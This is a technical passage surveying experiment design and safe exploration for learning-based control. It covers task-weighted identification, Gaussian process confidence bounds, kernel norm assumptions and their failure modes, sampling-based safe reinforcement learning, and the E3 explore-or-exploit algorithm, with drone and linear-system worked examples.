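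### Fitting the experiment to the controller

In application-oriented experiment design, engineers first decide how much performance they can afford to lose and then look for an experiment that is just informative enough. Let $\theta^\star$ be the true parameters of the system and $V(\theta)$ the loss from using a controller designed for $\theta$. In *On Optimal Input Design for Feed-forward Control* (2013), for example, $V$ is the output variance that remains after the controller has compensated for a measured disturbance. All parameters with $V(\theta)\le\varepsilon$ are acceptable. Near the truth, $V$ is approximately quadratic, like the gap of the linear controllers above:

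$$V(\theta)\approx\tfrac12(\theta-\theta^\star)^\top H\,(\theta-\theta^\star),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $V$ at $\theta^\star$. The acceptable parameters then form an ellipsoid that is long in the directions where errors are cheap and short where they are expensive.

The data produce a second ellipsoid. With enough measurements, the estimate $\hat\theta$ scatters around the truth with a normal distribution of covariance $P$, and with 95 per cent probability

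$$(\hat\theta-\theta^\star)^\top P^{-1}(\hat\theta-\theta^\star)\le c,$$

where $c$ is 5.99 for two parameters. *Applications Oriented Input Design in Time-Domain Through Cyclic Methods* (2014) requires the estimate to be acceptable with high probability. That holds if the second ellipsoid lies inside the first:

$$P^{-1}\succeq\frac{c}{2\varepsilon}\,H .$$

The symbol $\succeq$ means that the left side is at least as large as the right in every direction. $P^{-1}$ measures the information in the data and grows in proportion to the number of measurements. The engineer picks the experiment that satisfies the condition and uses the least input power, energy or time.

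For a drone, let $\theta_1$ be the drag and $\theta_2$ the extra lift near the ground, which matters little on a route that rarely descends. With errors $e_1$ and $e_2$, let the loss be $e_1^2+0.01\,e_2^2$ and the acceptable loss 0.01. The drone can then tolerate an error of 0.1 in the drag or 1 in the lift. Suppose each measurement reveals one of the two parameters, with noise of variance 1. After $n_1$ and $n_2$ measurements, the data ellipse is

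$$n_1e_1^2+n_2e_2^2\le5.99 .$$

The confidence ellipse lies inside the acceptable ellipse if $n_1\ge599.1$ and $n_2\ge5.99$, so the drone needs 600 measurements of the drag and 6 of the lift. This is about half the total it would need to meet the tolerance of 0.1 for both parameters, which takes 600 measurements of each. With ten parameters, only one of them important, $c$ rises to 18.3. The drone then needs about 2,000 measurements if only the important parameter must meet the 0.1 tolerance, and about 18,300 if all ten must.

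The important direction can be a combination of parameters rather than a single one. In the scalar linear example above, suppose the next state is $ax+bu$ plus noise, where $a$ and $b$ are both unknown and have a true value of 1. Errors in these two coefficients affect the loss only through the controller's gain $k$, so one combination of errors leaves the gain almost unchanged.

| Model | Gain | Gap |
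|---|---|---|
| $a=1.0,\ b=1.0$ | 0.618 | 0 |
| $a=1.1,\ b=1.0$ | 0.703 | 0.021 |
| $a=1.1,\ b=1.3$ | 0.608 | 0.0003 |
| $a=1.3,\ b=0.9$ | 0.950 | 0.289 |

The last two models are equally far from the truth, but the controller from one loses about 1,000 times as much as the controller from the other. Adding an error in $b$ to the model with $a=1.1$ even improves its controller.

The ellipsoid only approximates the acceptable set. In a two-parameter example for model predictive control, *Application Set Approximation in Optimal Input Design for Model Predictive Control* (2013) found that the ellipsoid contained 81 per cent of the acceptable samples. An ellipsoid that leaves out acceptable parameters makes the experiment longer than necessary.

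Bombois, Scorletti and Van den Hof (2005), in *Least Disturbing Closed-Loop Identification Experiment for Control*, apply the principle to a system already running under a controller. They look for the experiment that disturbs the system least and whose model still yields a controller that stabilises the real system and reaches a prescribed level of performance. Hjalmarsson, Gevers and De Bruyne (1996), in *For Model-based Control Design, Closed-loop Identification Gives Better Performance*, found that keeping the controller on during the experiment leads to the best final controller if the model class contains the true system.

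A simulation that Gevers describes shows how large the effect can be. The system is

$$y_t=1.4\,y_{t-1}-0.45\,y_{t-2}+u_{t-1}+0.25\,u_{t-2}+\text{noise},$$

and feedback with gain $C$ keeps it stable up to $C=2.2$. The engineer estimates the four coefficients from 1,000 measurements and picks the largest gain that stabilises every model in the 95 per cent ellipsoid. Without feedback during the experiment, this gain was 1.36 on average. With feedback, it was 2.04, although the output varied equally in both experiments. Stability at the limit requires $0.45+0.25\,C<1$, so only two of the four coefficients decide it.

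However, the comparison holds only the output variance equal. Feedback damps the output's slow swings, so the input can be much stronger at the same output variance, with about 65 times the power according to the equations. The comparison could turn out differently if input energy is the scarce resource.

### Task-optimal exploration

Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson (2021), in *Task-Optimal Exploration in Linear Dynamical Systems*, prove how much an agent can gain from this kind of weighting. Their agent runs a stable linear system for $T$ steps on a single trajectory, with a limit on average input power, and then commits to a controller. Only the final controller counts, so exploration has no cost apart from the power limit. Let $\Gamma$ be the average information per step that the agent's exploration yields about the parameters, and $\sigma^2$ the noise variance. The gap of the certainty-equivalent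 controller is then of order

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\operatorname{tr}\!\big(H\,\Gamma^{-1}\big).$$

$\Gamma^{-1}$ gives the estimation error in each direction, and the curvature $H$, called the model-task Hessian, weights that error by the resulting loss. The agent should choose inputs that minimize the trace of $H\Gamma^{-1}$. In the drone example, the average loss is $1/n_1+0.01/n_2$. The best split of $n$ total measurements is 10 to 1, in proportion to the square roots of the weights, and gives a loss of $1.21/n$. An even split gives $2.02/n$, so it needs about two thirds more data for the same loss.

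For large $T$, no method that explores within the power limit can improve on this rate by more than a constant and a logarithmic factor, however it turns the data into a controller. Certainty equivalence is therefore close to the best way to use any dataset.

The advantage of task-optimal exploration over uniform exploration depends on the system. In one example, all $d$ state coordinates behave alike, but errors in one of them raise the control cost more than errors in the others. Exploring for uniform accuracy then gives a loss about $d$ times that of task-optimal exploration, and exploring with the best random noise gives a loss about $d^2$ times as large. In another, one coordinate is slow to return to zero. Uniform exploration puts most of its energy into the other coordinates, because the slow one is easy to excite and quick to learn. But noise also drives the slow coordinate furthest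 from zero, so it accounts for most of the control cost, and the agent needs a more accurate model of it than of the others. As the coordinate gets slower, the advantage of task-optimal exploration grows without limit.

These systems are constructed to show a difference, but Wagenmaker and colleagues also simulated 15 systems with randomly generated actuators and costs. Task-optimal exploration again had the lowest average loss, even though the competing methods were designed with knowledge of the true system, which the task-optimal agent had to learn.

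An agent that pursues low cost from the start ends up with a worse controller than one that uses task-optimal exploration. If it keeps its regret to the order of $\sqrt T$, the gap of its final controller is at least of order $1/\sqrt T$, compared with $1/T$ for task-optimal exploration. The scalar example shows why. Under the optimal controller $u=-0.618\,x$, the data determine only the combination $a-0.618\,b$, so they cannot distinguish the true system from one with $a=1.309$ and $b=1.5$, for which the best gain is 0.683.

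The same curvature appears in the bounds of the 2023 nonlinear successor with the ten bumps, but there the agent must plan how to reach informative states. In the experiments, it restarts from a fixed state after every 50 steps. Task-driven exploration brought the excess cost down to 10 in fewer than 20 episodes on a simplified drone model, while random and uniform exploration took more than 40. It also needed roughly half as many episodes on a nonlinear car model. The theory assumes that the loss is smooth and the best controller is unique. A hard constraint can make the loss non-smooth, and the curvature then understates how much accuracy the agent needs.

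*High Effort, Low Gain* (Chatzikiriakos, Jamieson and Iannelli, 2025) shows that a designed experiment sometimes has little or no advantage over random noise. The paper studies how to pick the true linear system from a finite list of candidates. In its example, a single input drives the one uncertain part of the system, and random noise is already optimal. With $d$ more inputs that affect only known parts, noise spreads its power over all $d+1$ inputs, so only $1/(d+1)$ of that power is useful. The goal is identification, with no control cost, but in the drone example too, a designed experiment helps a lot only if the agent can ignore much of the system.

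### Value equivalence

The same idea applies to the choice of model once the data are in. An agent that plans in a Markov decision process repeatedly computes the Bellman update

$$\mathcal T_\pi v(x)=\mathbb E\big[r(x,u)+\gamma\,v(x')\big],$$

which adds the immediate reward to the discounted value $v$ of the next state $x'$ under a policy $\pi$. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call two models value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions $v$, if both models give the same updates for all of them. Suppose a door leads at random to one of two rooms from which the agent can earn the same reward. A model that always predicts the first room is wrong half the time, but the agent loses nothing by planning with it. This is also how the agent of Agarwal and colleagues could plan well with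 transition probabilities that were almost all wrong.

The set of equivalent models shrinks as policies and functions are added. With 10 states, 4 actions and known rewards, the transition probabilities contain 360 free numbers. Requiring correct updates for every action and five independent functions leaves at most 200 of them free. With ten independent functions, only the true model remains.

The choice of which parts to model accurately matters most when the agent's model class is too simple to include the true environment. Grimm and colleagues prove that the usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, can then miss a value-equivalent model even if the class contains one, so the model that best predicts the next state may not be the best one for planning.

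### Finding out what is relevant

All of these methods face the problem that the curvature $H$ and the relevant value functions depend on the true dynamics, which the agent does not know. Gevers notes that every problem of optimal experiment design has this difficulty. It is worse when the best data come from running the final controller, because the agent needs those data to design that controller.

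Engineers usually respond by fitting a model, designing a controller, collecting new data with it and starting again. According to Gevers, this procedure does not generally converge to the best controller available and may even fail to reach a stable one. It still spread quickly in the process industry, where most of the improvement typically came after the first round with feedback. Engineers there often worked with models much simpler than the real system. Wagenmaker and colleagues can prove more because they assume that the model class contains the true system. Their agent recomputes $H$ from its latest estimate at the start of each phase, and each phase is twice as long as the one before. The error in $H$ then adds only terms that shrink faster than the main part of the bound.

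In nonlinear systems, iteration alone can get stuck on a wrong estimate. $H$ describes the effect of small changes around the current estimate, so it may assign zero weight to a region that the estimate wrongly rules out. If the robot's model assigns the better corridor a value of 1, the robot never enters it and never finds the mistake. Wagenmaker and colleagues therefore add a small amount of uniform exploration.

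Another remedy is to plan with the most favourable model that the data still allow. The robot then tries an unfamiliar corridor only if it could be worth more than the 10 it already has, so it can leave a corridor worth at most 9 unmeasured. Prajapat and colleagues also have their agent learn the dynamics only as far as near-optimal performance requires.

A dual controller can determine which parameters matter as part of its planning. Klenske and Hennig simulated a single run with two unknown parameters, only one of which affected the later cost. An agent with a bonus for uncertainty chose at random which of the two to explore. An approximate dual controller identified the relevant parameter early and ignored the other, because its plan included the future cost. The dual controller had the advantage of a model class that could represent the system perfectly.

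An agent that models accurately only what its current task requires may have to learn again when the task changes. If the goal in the ten-bump example moves from $c_1$ to $c_2$, a coefficient that the agent had good reason to ignore becomes critical. If the drone's new route runs close to the ground and lift becomes as important as drag, the drone needs 594 more measurements. Its total is then 1,200, the same as for uniform accuracy from the start, so in this example selectivity at worst postpones the measurements. But the drone flies badly until it has them, and on a run without resets it may no longer be able to reach the states where it could collect them.

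An agent that expects new tasks can aim for something in between. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) considers the case where a system's dynamics have changed and only a limited number of test trajectories can be run before the next task is known. Its method chooses tests for their value across a distribution of possible tasks. In the quadratic approximation, this amounts to averaging $H$ over the tasks. *Information-theoretic receding-horizon active learning of nonlinear dynamical systems* (2026) instead presents a method that uses data from a single trajectory to make the model accurate over a region of states and actions that the designer specifies in advance. This requires no knowledge of the reward, but the designer must know which states and actions future tasks will involve.

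## How an agent can tell how wrong its model is

The accuracy requirements above limit how far the learned model can be from the true dynamics, but the agent does not know the true dynamics. It can compare its predictions with what actually happened, but each comparison includes noise and covers only a state the agent has visited. To bound the model's error in other states, the agent must assume a limit on how quickly the dynamics vary across states. Much of the work on safe learning uses Gaussian process regression to express this assumption.

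### Gaussian process regression

Gaussian process regression estimates an unknown function from noisy measurements and also computes how uncertain the estimate is at every input. Here an input $z=(x,u)$ is a state together with an action, and the agent fits one function for each component of the next state. It starts from a kernel $k(z,z')$, which describes how closely the function's values at two inputs are related. A common choice for a single number $z$ is the squared exponential kernel

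$$k(z,z')=\exp\Big(-\frac{(z-z')^2}{2\ell^2}\Big).$$

It equals 1 when the inputs are the same and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The length scale $\ell$ determines how far away a measurement is still informative.

Suppose the agent has measured $y=(y_1,\dots,y_n)$ at the inputs $z_1,\dots,z_n$, with noise of variance $\lambda$. Let $K_n$ be the matrix of kernel values between the measured inputs and $k_n(z)$ the list of kernel values between them and $z$. The posterior mean and variance are

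$$\mu_n(z)=k_n(z)^\top(K_n+\lambda I)^{-1}y,\qquad \sigma_n^2(z)=k(z,z)-k_n(z)^\top(K_n+\lambda I)^{-1}k_n(z).$$

The posterior mean $\mu_n$ serves as the learned model, and the posterior standard deviation $\sigma_n$ measures its uncertainty.

For example, a drone has to learn how much speed it loses to drag in one time step at each airspeed. Let $\ell$ be 2 metres per second and the noise have a standard deviation of 0.1, so $\lambda=0.01$. The drone measures a loss of 0.5 at 4 metres per second and then 0.9 at 6.

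| Airspeed | Mean after one measurement | Standard deviation | Mean after two | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.74 |

The model predicts less drag at 8 metres per second than at 6, which is physically wrong, because its estimate returns to zero far from the data. The standard deviation is large there, so the agent can tell that it shouldn't trust the estimate. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) make the estimate return to the prediction of a prior model, such as a simulator, so the agent only has to learn how the real system differs from that model.

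For a fixed kernel, $\sigma_n$ depends on the measured inputs but not on the measured values, so the agent can work out in advance how much a measurement at a given input would reduce its uncertainty. It can't know, however, whether its actions will take it to that input.

### From uncertainty to an error bound

If the dynamics were a random draw from the Gaussian process, the true value at any one input would lie within two standard deviations of the mean about 95 per cent of the time. But the true dynamics are fixed, as Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) stress in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, and a safe agent needs a bound that holds at all inputs and all times together. Such a bound has the form

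$$|f^\star(z)-\mu_n(z)|\le\sqrt{\beta_n}\,\sigma_n(z)\qquad\text{for all }z\text{ and }n,$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. For a state with $n_x$ components, Prajapat and colleagues use, for each component,

$$\sqrt{\beta_n}=B+\sqrt{\ln\det(I+K_n/\lambda)+2\ln(n_x/\delta)}.$$

$B$ is an assumed upper limit on the true function's norm, which measures how large and how steep the function is relative to the kernel. In the drone example, a function that swings from 1 to −1 within 2 metres per second has a norm of at least 2.3. The minimum norm rises to 4.1 if the same swing happens within 1 metre per second, and to 8.1 if it happens within half a metre per second. A small $B$ therefore rules out sudden changes between measured points.

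The determinant measures the information in the data, and the last term accounts for the accepted failure probability $\delta$. With $B=2$ and $\delta=0.05$, $\sqrt{\beta_n}$ is 5.8 after the drone's two measurements, about three times the usual two standard deviations. The bound on the error at 5 metres per second is then 1.1, which is larger than the estimate. After 100 measurements, all at 4 metres per second, the error at that speed is at most 0.059, and after 10,000 it is at most about 0.006. Lowering $\delta$ from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent widens the bound after 100 measurements by only 15 per cent.

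The 50-step plan with $L=0.9$ needed a model error below 0.00125. At this noise level, the drone would need about 300,000 measurements at a single airspeed to guarantee an error that small.

The confidence set $\mathcal F_n$ contains every model that satisfies the bound at all inputs. Two such models can differ by at most the confidence width

$$w_n(z)=2\sqrt{\beta_n}\,\sigma_n(z).$$

Because $\sqrt{\beta_n}$ grows with the data, a new bound can be looser than an old one in places the agent has not visited. At 8 metres per second, the bound after two measurements allows an error of 4.4, while the earlier bound, from the norm alone, allowed only 2. Prajapat and colleagues apply all earlier bounds along with the new one, so the confidence set never grows.

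More data reduce $\sigma_n$ but not the noise. After 100 measurements at 4 metres per second, the drone knows the average loss to within 0.059, but individual readings still vary with a standard deviation of 0.1. An agent that explored wherever its predictions were wrong would keep returning to the gustiest place and soon learn nothing more there. It should explore where $\sigma_n$ is large. In the method of Prajapat and colleagues, noise also limits how accurately the agent can learn, and the smallest tolerance it can reach is proportional to the largest possible disturbance.

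### Why surprises run out

The information in $n$ measurements is the sum of what each one added:

$$\tfrac12\ln\det(I+K_n/\lambda)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tfrac12\ln\Big(1+\frac{\sigma_{i-1}^2(z_i)}{\lambda}\Big).$$

A measurement adds a lot of information if the agent was very uncertain at that input just before, and almost none if it was not. The maximum information gain $\gamma_N$ is the most information that any $N$ measurements could add.

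Call a state surprising if $\sigma_n$ is at least $s$ when the agent reaches it. Each surprising measurement adds at least $\frac12\ln(1+s^2/\lambda)$, and $m$ of them together cannot add more than $\gamma_m$:

$$m\cdot\tfrac12\ln\Big(1+\frac{s^2}{\lambda}\Big)\le\gamma_m .$$

The left side grows in proportion to $m$. If $\gamma_m$ grows more slowly, the inequality fails beyond some $m$, so the agent can meet at most that many surprising states.

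The kernel determines how soon this happens. If the drone assumes that drag is the same at every speed, it has one number to learn, and $\gamma_m=\frac12\ln(1+m/\lambda)$. For $s=0.05$, the inequality then allows at most 36 surprises, but the true number is 4, so the bound can be quite loose. If the values at different inputs were unrelated, every new input would be as surprising as the first, $\gamma_m$ would grow in proportion to $m$, and the surprises would never end. Vignola and colleagues note that for the squared exponential kernel on a bounded range of inputs, $\gamma_N$ grows only as a power of $\log N$. For the Matérn kernels, which allow rougher functions, it grows as a power of $N$ that depends on the assumed smoothness.

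This limit applies only to states the agent visits. Elsewhere the width may stay large forever, so the agent has to seek out uncertain states. The method in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) always chooses the most uncertain experiment it can certify as safe, and stops when that experiment's $\sigma_n$ is below a threshold. It stops after finitely many experiments because only finitely many can have a $\sigma_n$ above the threshold.

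A small $\sigma_n$ is not quite enough, because $\sqrt{\beta_n}$ grows roughly as the square root of the information. Vignola and colleagues therefore require $\gamma_N^3$ to grow more slowly than $N$. To come within $\varepsilon$ of optimal, their agent needs on the order of $\gamma^3/\varepsilon^2$ training episodes. One factor of $\gamma$ comes from the number of surprises. The second arises because a larger $\sqrt{\beta_n}$ requires a smaller $\sigma_n$, and the third because the agent plans with the model's trajectories but collects data on the real ones.

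Many analyses also use $\gamma_N$ in $\sqrt{\beta_n}$, as if the agent had gathered as much information as possible. Fiedler and colleagues recommend using a determinant computed from the actual data instead, which is easier to compute and gives a tighter bound.

### When the assumed norm is wrong

The guarantee depends on $B$, which the agent cannot learn from its data. The smoothest curve through any finite set of noise-free points has a norm no larger than the true function's, so the data provide only a lower limit on that norm. If the drone's two readings were exact, the norm would have to be at least 0.90, but the true drag curve could still have a spike at 5 metres per second and a norm of 50. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that an upper limit cannot currently be derived from typical engineering knowledge.

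The evidence on what happens when $B$ is wrong comes from safe Bayesian optimisation, a related problem in which an algorithm tunes a machine's settings and must never try one that performs below a threshold. The best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, uses the same confidence bounds for the performance function. Fiedler and colleagues reported that, as far as they knew, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had replaced $\sqrt{\beta_n}$ with a heuristic, which invalidates the safety proof. One reason was that the older formulas were so conservative that they could prevent exploration altogether. Their variant, Real-β-SafeOpt, uses the newer bounds and keeps the proof, provided that $B$ is valid. According to the 2025 paper, numerical experiments show significant safety violations when $B$ is invalid. The violations could be worse with a dynamics model, because its errors can also compound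 over a plan.

The simplest remedy is to choose a very large $B$. Brogat-Motte and colleagues consider a known limit on the norm a reasonable minimal assumption and suggest overestimating it when in doubt, although this slows exploration. In the drone example, raising $B$ from 2 to 20 makes the bound after 100 measurements four times as wide, and the agent then needs more than 16 times as many measurements to return to the old width. If the initial safe behaviour leaves little margin, the agent may be unable to certify any experiment.

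Fiedler and colleagues also propose an algorithm, LoSBO, whose safety does not depend on the norm. It uses a Lipschitz constant $L$ for the performance function and a limit $E$ on the noise. If a setting $z'$ gave the reading $y'$, a new setting $z$ is safe when

$$y'-E-L\,|z-z'|\ge h,$$

where $h$ is the lowest acceptable performance. With a reading of 0.8, $E=0.1$, $L=0.5$ and $h=0.3$, every setting within 0.8 of the old one is safe. The Gaussian process only helps to decide which safe setting to try next, so a wrong norm can waste experiments but cannot cause a violation. In simulations, LoSBO stayed safe and outperformed existing algorithms on several classes of functions. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that $L$ and $E$ are unknown too and that $L$ is about as hard to estimate as the norm. The objection is fair, but SafeOpt in its original form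 already needs $L$ in addition to $B$. An engineer is also more likely to know how steeply a machine's performance can change than to know the norm of a function under a particular kernel.

Another approach is to estimate the norm. The norm of the posterior mean is an obvious estimate, but it tends to be too small when data are sparse. *PACSBO* (2024) corrects it with a neural network trained on artificial random functions with known norms. The network's inputs are the norm of the posterior mean and a measure of how densely the data cover the range. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* adds a safety proof for the complete algorithm. The estimate is still reliable only to the extent that the real function resembles the artificial ones, and a spike between measurements would not affect the network's inputs.

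Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, estimate the norm by extrapolation instead. As the grid of points becomes finer, the norm of the smoothest curve through them rises towards the true norm. For certain kernels, theory shows that its square is close to $c_1-c_2h^{b}$, where $h$ measures the spacing of the points. If the squared norm is 3.2, 3.6 and 3.8 at spacings of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the fit gives $c_1=4$, so the estimated norm is $\sqrt{4}=2$. A second version of the method estimates an upper limit on the norm.

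Their approach needs a function that one can evaluate without noise or danger, such as an existing controller that is too slow to run in real time. The function must also be smoother than the kernel requires, and the theory excludes the squared exponential kernel. An agent learning dynamics on a single run has noisy data and cannot safely sample anywhere it chooses, so for now it has to assume a value for $B$.

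### Fitted kernels and changing dynamics

The error bound also assumes that the kernel was chosen before the data were seen, but in practice many agents fit it to the data they have just collected. Goodall (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, picks the length scales and variances that make the observed data most probable. The paper's safety claim applies once the model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence set contains the true dynamics with the stated probability.

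A badly fitted length scale can make a model miscalibrated without any visible sign. After the drone's first measurement, the standard deviation at 8 metres per second was 0.99 with $\ell=2$, but it would have been 0.48 with $\ell=8$. A drone that has only flown slowly, where drag hardly varies, could easily fit the longer scale and become overconfident about high speeds. One remedy from 2019, cited in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, gradually shortens the length scale and raises $B$ until the set of allowed functions includes the true one. The agent does not know when it has reached that point, so early experiments may still be unsafe.

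The true function may also lie outside the set whatever the value of $B$. Wenzel and colleagues note that the squared exponential kernel allows a rather small class of functions. Matérn kernels allow more functions, but an impact or a sudden loss of grip may violate their smoothness assumption too.

Drift causes a different failure, because $\sigma_n$ depends on where the agent took its measurements, not when. Suppose the drone has made 100 measurements at 4 metres per second when a damaged propeller raises the loss there by 0.2. After 100 more measurements, the model averages the old and new data and is off by 0.1. Its guaranteed error has fallen to 0.042, so the agent has become more confident in a wrong model. Adding time as an input to the kernel makes old measurements lose their influence. But every moment is then partly new to the model, so the information gain keeps growing in proportion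 to time and the agent can never permanently stop measuring. Brogat-Motte and colleagues leave abrupt changes in the dynamics to future work.

### Sampling models from the confidence set

Even with a valid confidence set, checking a plan against every model in it is usually intractable. Vignola and colleagues replace the set with $M$ random functions drawn from the Gaussian process, and they accept a policy only if it meets the safety limit under all of them. The method works if at least one sampled function is close to the true dynamics. To have one within $\zeta$ of the truth at all inputs, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough that

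$$M\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-p)},\qquad p=e^{-n_x\left(B^2/2+\phi(\zeta)\right)} .$$

Here $e^{-\phi(\zeta)}$ is the probability that a random function with mean zero stays within $\zeta$ of zero everywhere. The term $B^2/2$ accounts for a true function that is not zero. All $n_x$ components have to be close at once. The agent does not need to know which sample is close, because the policy has to be safe under every sample.

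As data arrive, the agent clips each sampled function to the current confidence bounds. If the bounds are valid, clipping can only move a sample towards the truth. To cover the remaining distance, the agent lowers the permitted expected cost by

$$\Delta_\zeta=\zeta\sqrt{n_x}\,\frac{T^2C_{\max}}{\sqrt\lambda},$$

where $T$ is the length of an episode and $C_{\max}$ the highest cost per step. This has the same form as the bound of Kakade and colleagues above.

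The guarantee of Vignola and colleagues holds for any fixed true dynamics whose norm is within $B$. This makes it stronger than the probabilistic guarantee of Naveed and colleagues, which holds relative to the distribution that generates the samples. However, it requires a very large number of samples. With four state components, $B=2$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives nearly 9,000 samples even if $\phi(\zeta)$ were zero. With 100 steps, a maximum cost of 1 per step and noise of 0.1, lowering the cost limit by no more than 10 requires $\zeta\le0.00005$. Such a small $\zeta$ makes $\phi$ large and $M$ grow exponentially.

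Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples in their experiments with Gaussian processes, a number they took from an earlier method to keep the amount of computation comparable. By the formula, 30 samples are enough for a four-component state only if $B$ is below about 1.1. The agent still learned to swing up a pendulum and a pole on a cart without exceeding the safety limit in any of five repetitions. An agent that checked only the mean model exceeded it on both tasks.

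This evidence shows that the formula is very loose on two simulated tasks, but five repetitions are too few to establish a small failure probability. The main experiments also drew a fresh random error at every step instead of following one sampled function throughout, a shortcut that the proof does not cover. In a separate comparison, functions drawn once at the start and then clipped, as in the proof, also caused no violations, but functions redrawn after each update caused small violations on the cart task.

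Gaussian processes become slow with large datasets because computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. For a remote-controlled race car with 45 input dimensions, Vignola and colleagues replaced the sampled functions with five neural networks and treated their disagreement as uncertainty. They first trained the networks on 25,000 transitions recorded under a safe but suboptimal policy. Over 75 episodes, repeated three times, the car improved on its initial policy and kept its collision cost within the limit, while a version that used only the average prediction had higher costs. They call the neural-network method an empirical heuristic because their theorems do not apply to it. Even with Gaussian processes, their guarantee covers only episodes with resets and a limit on expected cost, and they leave single runs and state-wise constraints to future work.

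### Estimating the probability of safety directly

Brogat-Motte and colleagues study continuous-time systems with random disturbances of unknown strength, such as a drone in wind that is gusty in some places and calm in others. The agent can't remove this noise, but it can learn its effect. It chooses a control from a family with $m$ adjustable parameters, runs it $Q$ times, and estimates how the resulting states are distributed at each moment, instead of predicting one step at a time. This gives the probability that the system is in the safe region at that moment. Kernel regression then extends the estimate to controls the agent has not tried.

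The agent may try a new control only if the estimated probability of safety, minus a multiple of $\sigma_n$, stays above a threshold until the end of the run. The probability of ending in a region from which a reset is possible must pass the same test. The method estimates the outcome of a whole run, so it does not compound one-step errors. But it needs many runs from the same starting distribution, so an agent with a single run cannot use it.

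Its guarantee also requires many more runs when the target error $\eta$ is small. For sufficiently smooth dynamics, the agent needs to try at most on the order of $\eta^{-3}$ controls. If it tries $N$ controls, about $N^3$ runs of each are enough, so the bound on total runs is of order $\eta^{-12}$, and halving the error multiplies it by 4,096. As the dynamics get smoother, the bound approaches order $\eta^{-4}$, and halving the error multiplies it by only 16. These are upper bounds with unspecified constants, and the simulated demonstration used only 200 runs to estimate the safety of each control.

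The error guarantee covers only controls that the agent has certified as safe. In the simulation, Brogat-Motte and colleagues also tested predictions across the wider range of controls. The mean squared error of the predicted safety probability was 0.70 under the strictest safety threshold, compared with 0.002 when the agent could explore freely. An error of 0.70 is very large for a probability, but the model mostly errs by underestimating safety. Where the agent has no data, the estimated probability of safety returns to zero, so the agent treats unexplored controls as unsafe.

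## When to stop exploring if nothing is forbidden

Without safety constraints, the agent may try any action, and only the lost reward limits how long it should explore. Suppose each exploratory step costs 1 unit of reward and $n$ such steps leave a model error of $1/\sqrt n$. The agent then exploits for the rest of a run of $T$ steps, with $T$ much larger than $n$. If the loss per step is the square of the model error, as in linear systems with quadratic cost, the total loss is about

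$$n+\frac{T}{n}.$$

For $T=10{,}000$, the minimum is at $n=100$, with a total loss of 200. At that point, one more experiment costs 1 and lowers the loss per step by about $1/n^2=0.0001$, which is also worth 1 over 10,000 steps. If the loss per step is instead proportional to the error, the total is

$$n+\frac{T}{\sqrt n}.$$

The minimum is then at about $n=292$, with a total loss of about 877.

The quadratic case gives $n=\sqrt T$ and a total loss of $2\sqrt T$. The linear case gives $n=(T/2)^{2/3}$ and a total loss of about $1.9\,T^{2/3}$.

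| Run length $T$ | Quadratic: $n$ | Quadratic: total loss | Linear: $n$ | Linear: total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 200 | 292 | 877 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 6,300 | 18,900 |

A longer run justifies more exploration, though exploration should take up a smaller share of the run. In the quadratic case, exploring for half or twice the best time raises the total loss by only 25 per cent. If the loss per step is $C/n$ with an unknown $C$, the best $n$ is $\sqrt{CT}$, so a guess at $C$ that is off by a factor of four puts $n$ off by a factor of two and raises the loss by the same 25 per cent.

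A wrong guess at the length of the run can cause a larger loss. An agent that plans for 10,000 steps and stops exploring after 100 loses about 10,100 if the run lasts a million steps, five times the minimum possible loss. The formula also assumes a known rate at which the agent's error falls. The rules below replace this assumption with a test on the data.

### Known and unknown states

Kearns and Singh's E3 algorithm ("Explicit Explore or Exploit") uses planning to decide whether to explore or exploit. It applies to finite Markov decision processes and works on one continuous run. Earlier work with comparable guarantees had assumed that the agent could be reset.

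E3 divides states into known states, which the agent has visited often enough (MIT OpenCourseWare, *Lecture Note 9*), and unknown states. In an unknown state, the agent tries the action it has used least there. In a known state, it plans over the next $H$ steps with a model of the known states only, in which entering an unknown state ends the run with no further reward. If the best plan in this model earns within $\alpha$ of the optimal return, the agent carries it out. Otherwise, it follows the plan most likely to reach an unknown state.

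The second plan has a guaranteed chance of success. Let $J^\star$ be the optimal return over $H$ steps, $G$ the largest possible return, and $p$ the probability that the optimal policy reaches an unknown state within $H$ steps. Runs that stay among known states earn the same in the restricted model as in reality, and the other runs earn at most $G$. With $J_{\text{known}}$ for the return in the restricted model,

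$$J^\star\le J_{\text{known}}(\pi^\star)+p\,G .$$

If no plan in the restricted model comes within $\alpha$ of $J^\star$, then $J_{\text{known}}(\pi^\star)<J^\star-\alpha$, and therefore $p>\alpha/G$. So the agent either can earn a near-optimal return now or has a fair chance of learning something new. The simulation lemma bounds the small error that the estimated model adds to both sides.

In a 50-step task with rewards between 0 and 1, an $\alpha$ of 1 gives the agent at least a 2 per cent chance of reaching an unknown state on each attempt. With 100 states, 4 actions and 1,000 tries of each action, the agent can make at most 400,000 visits to unknown states. If each visit takes an average of 50 attempts of 50 steps, exploration could take up to a billion steps. The theoretical advance was that the bound is polynomial in the size of the problem, but it is not a practical estimate of how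 long exploration takes.

E3 can stop exploring while many states are unknown, because its test concerns only the return. This is a form of the task-relevant accuracy described earlier. The test requires $J^\star$, which the agent would not normally know. Kearns and Singh assume it is known for their main proof, then remove the assumption.

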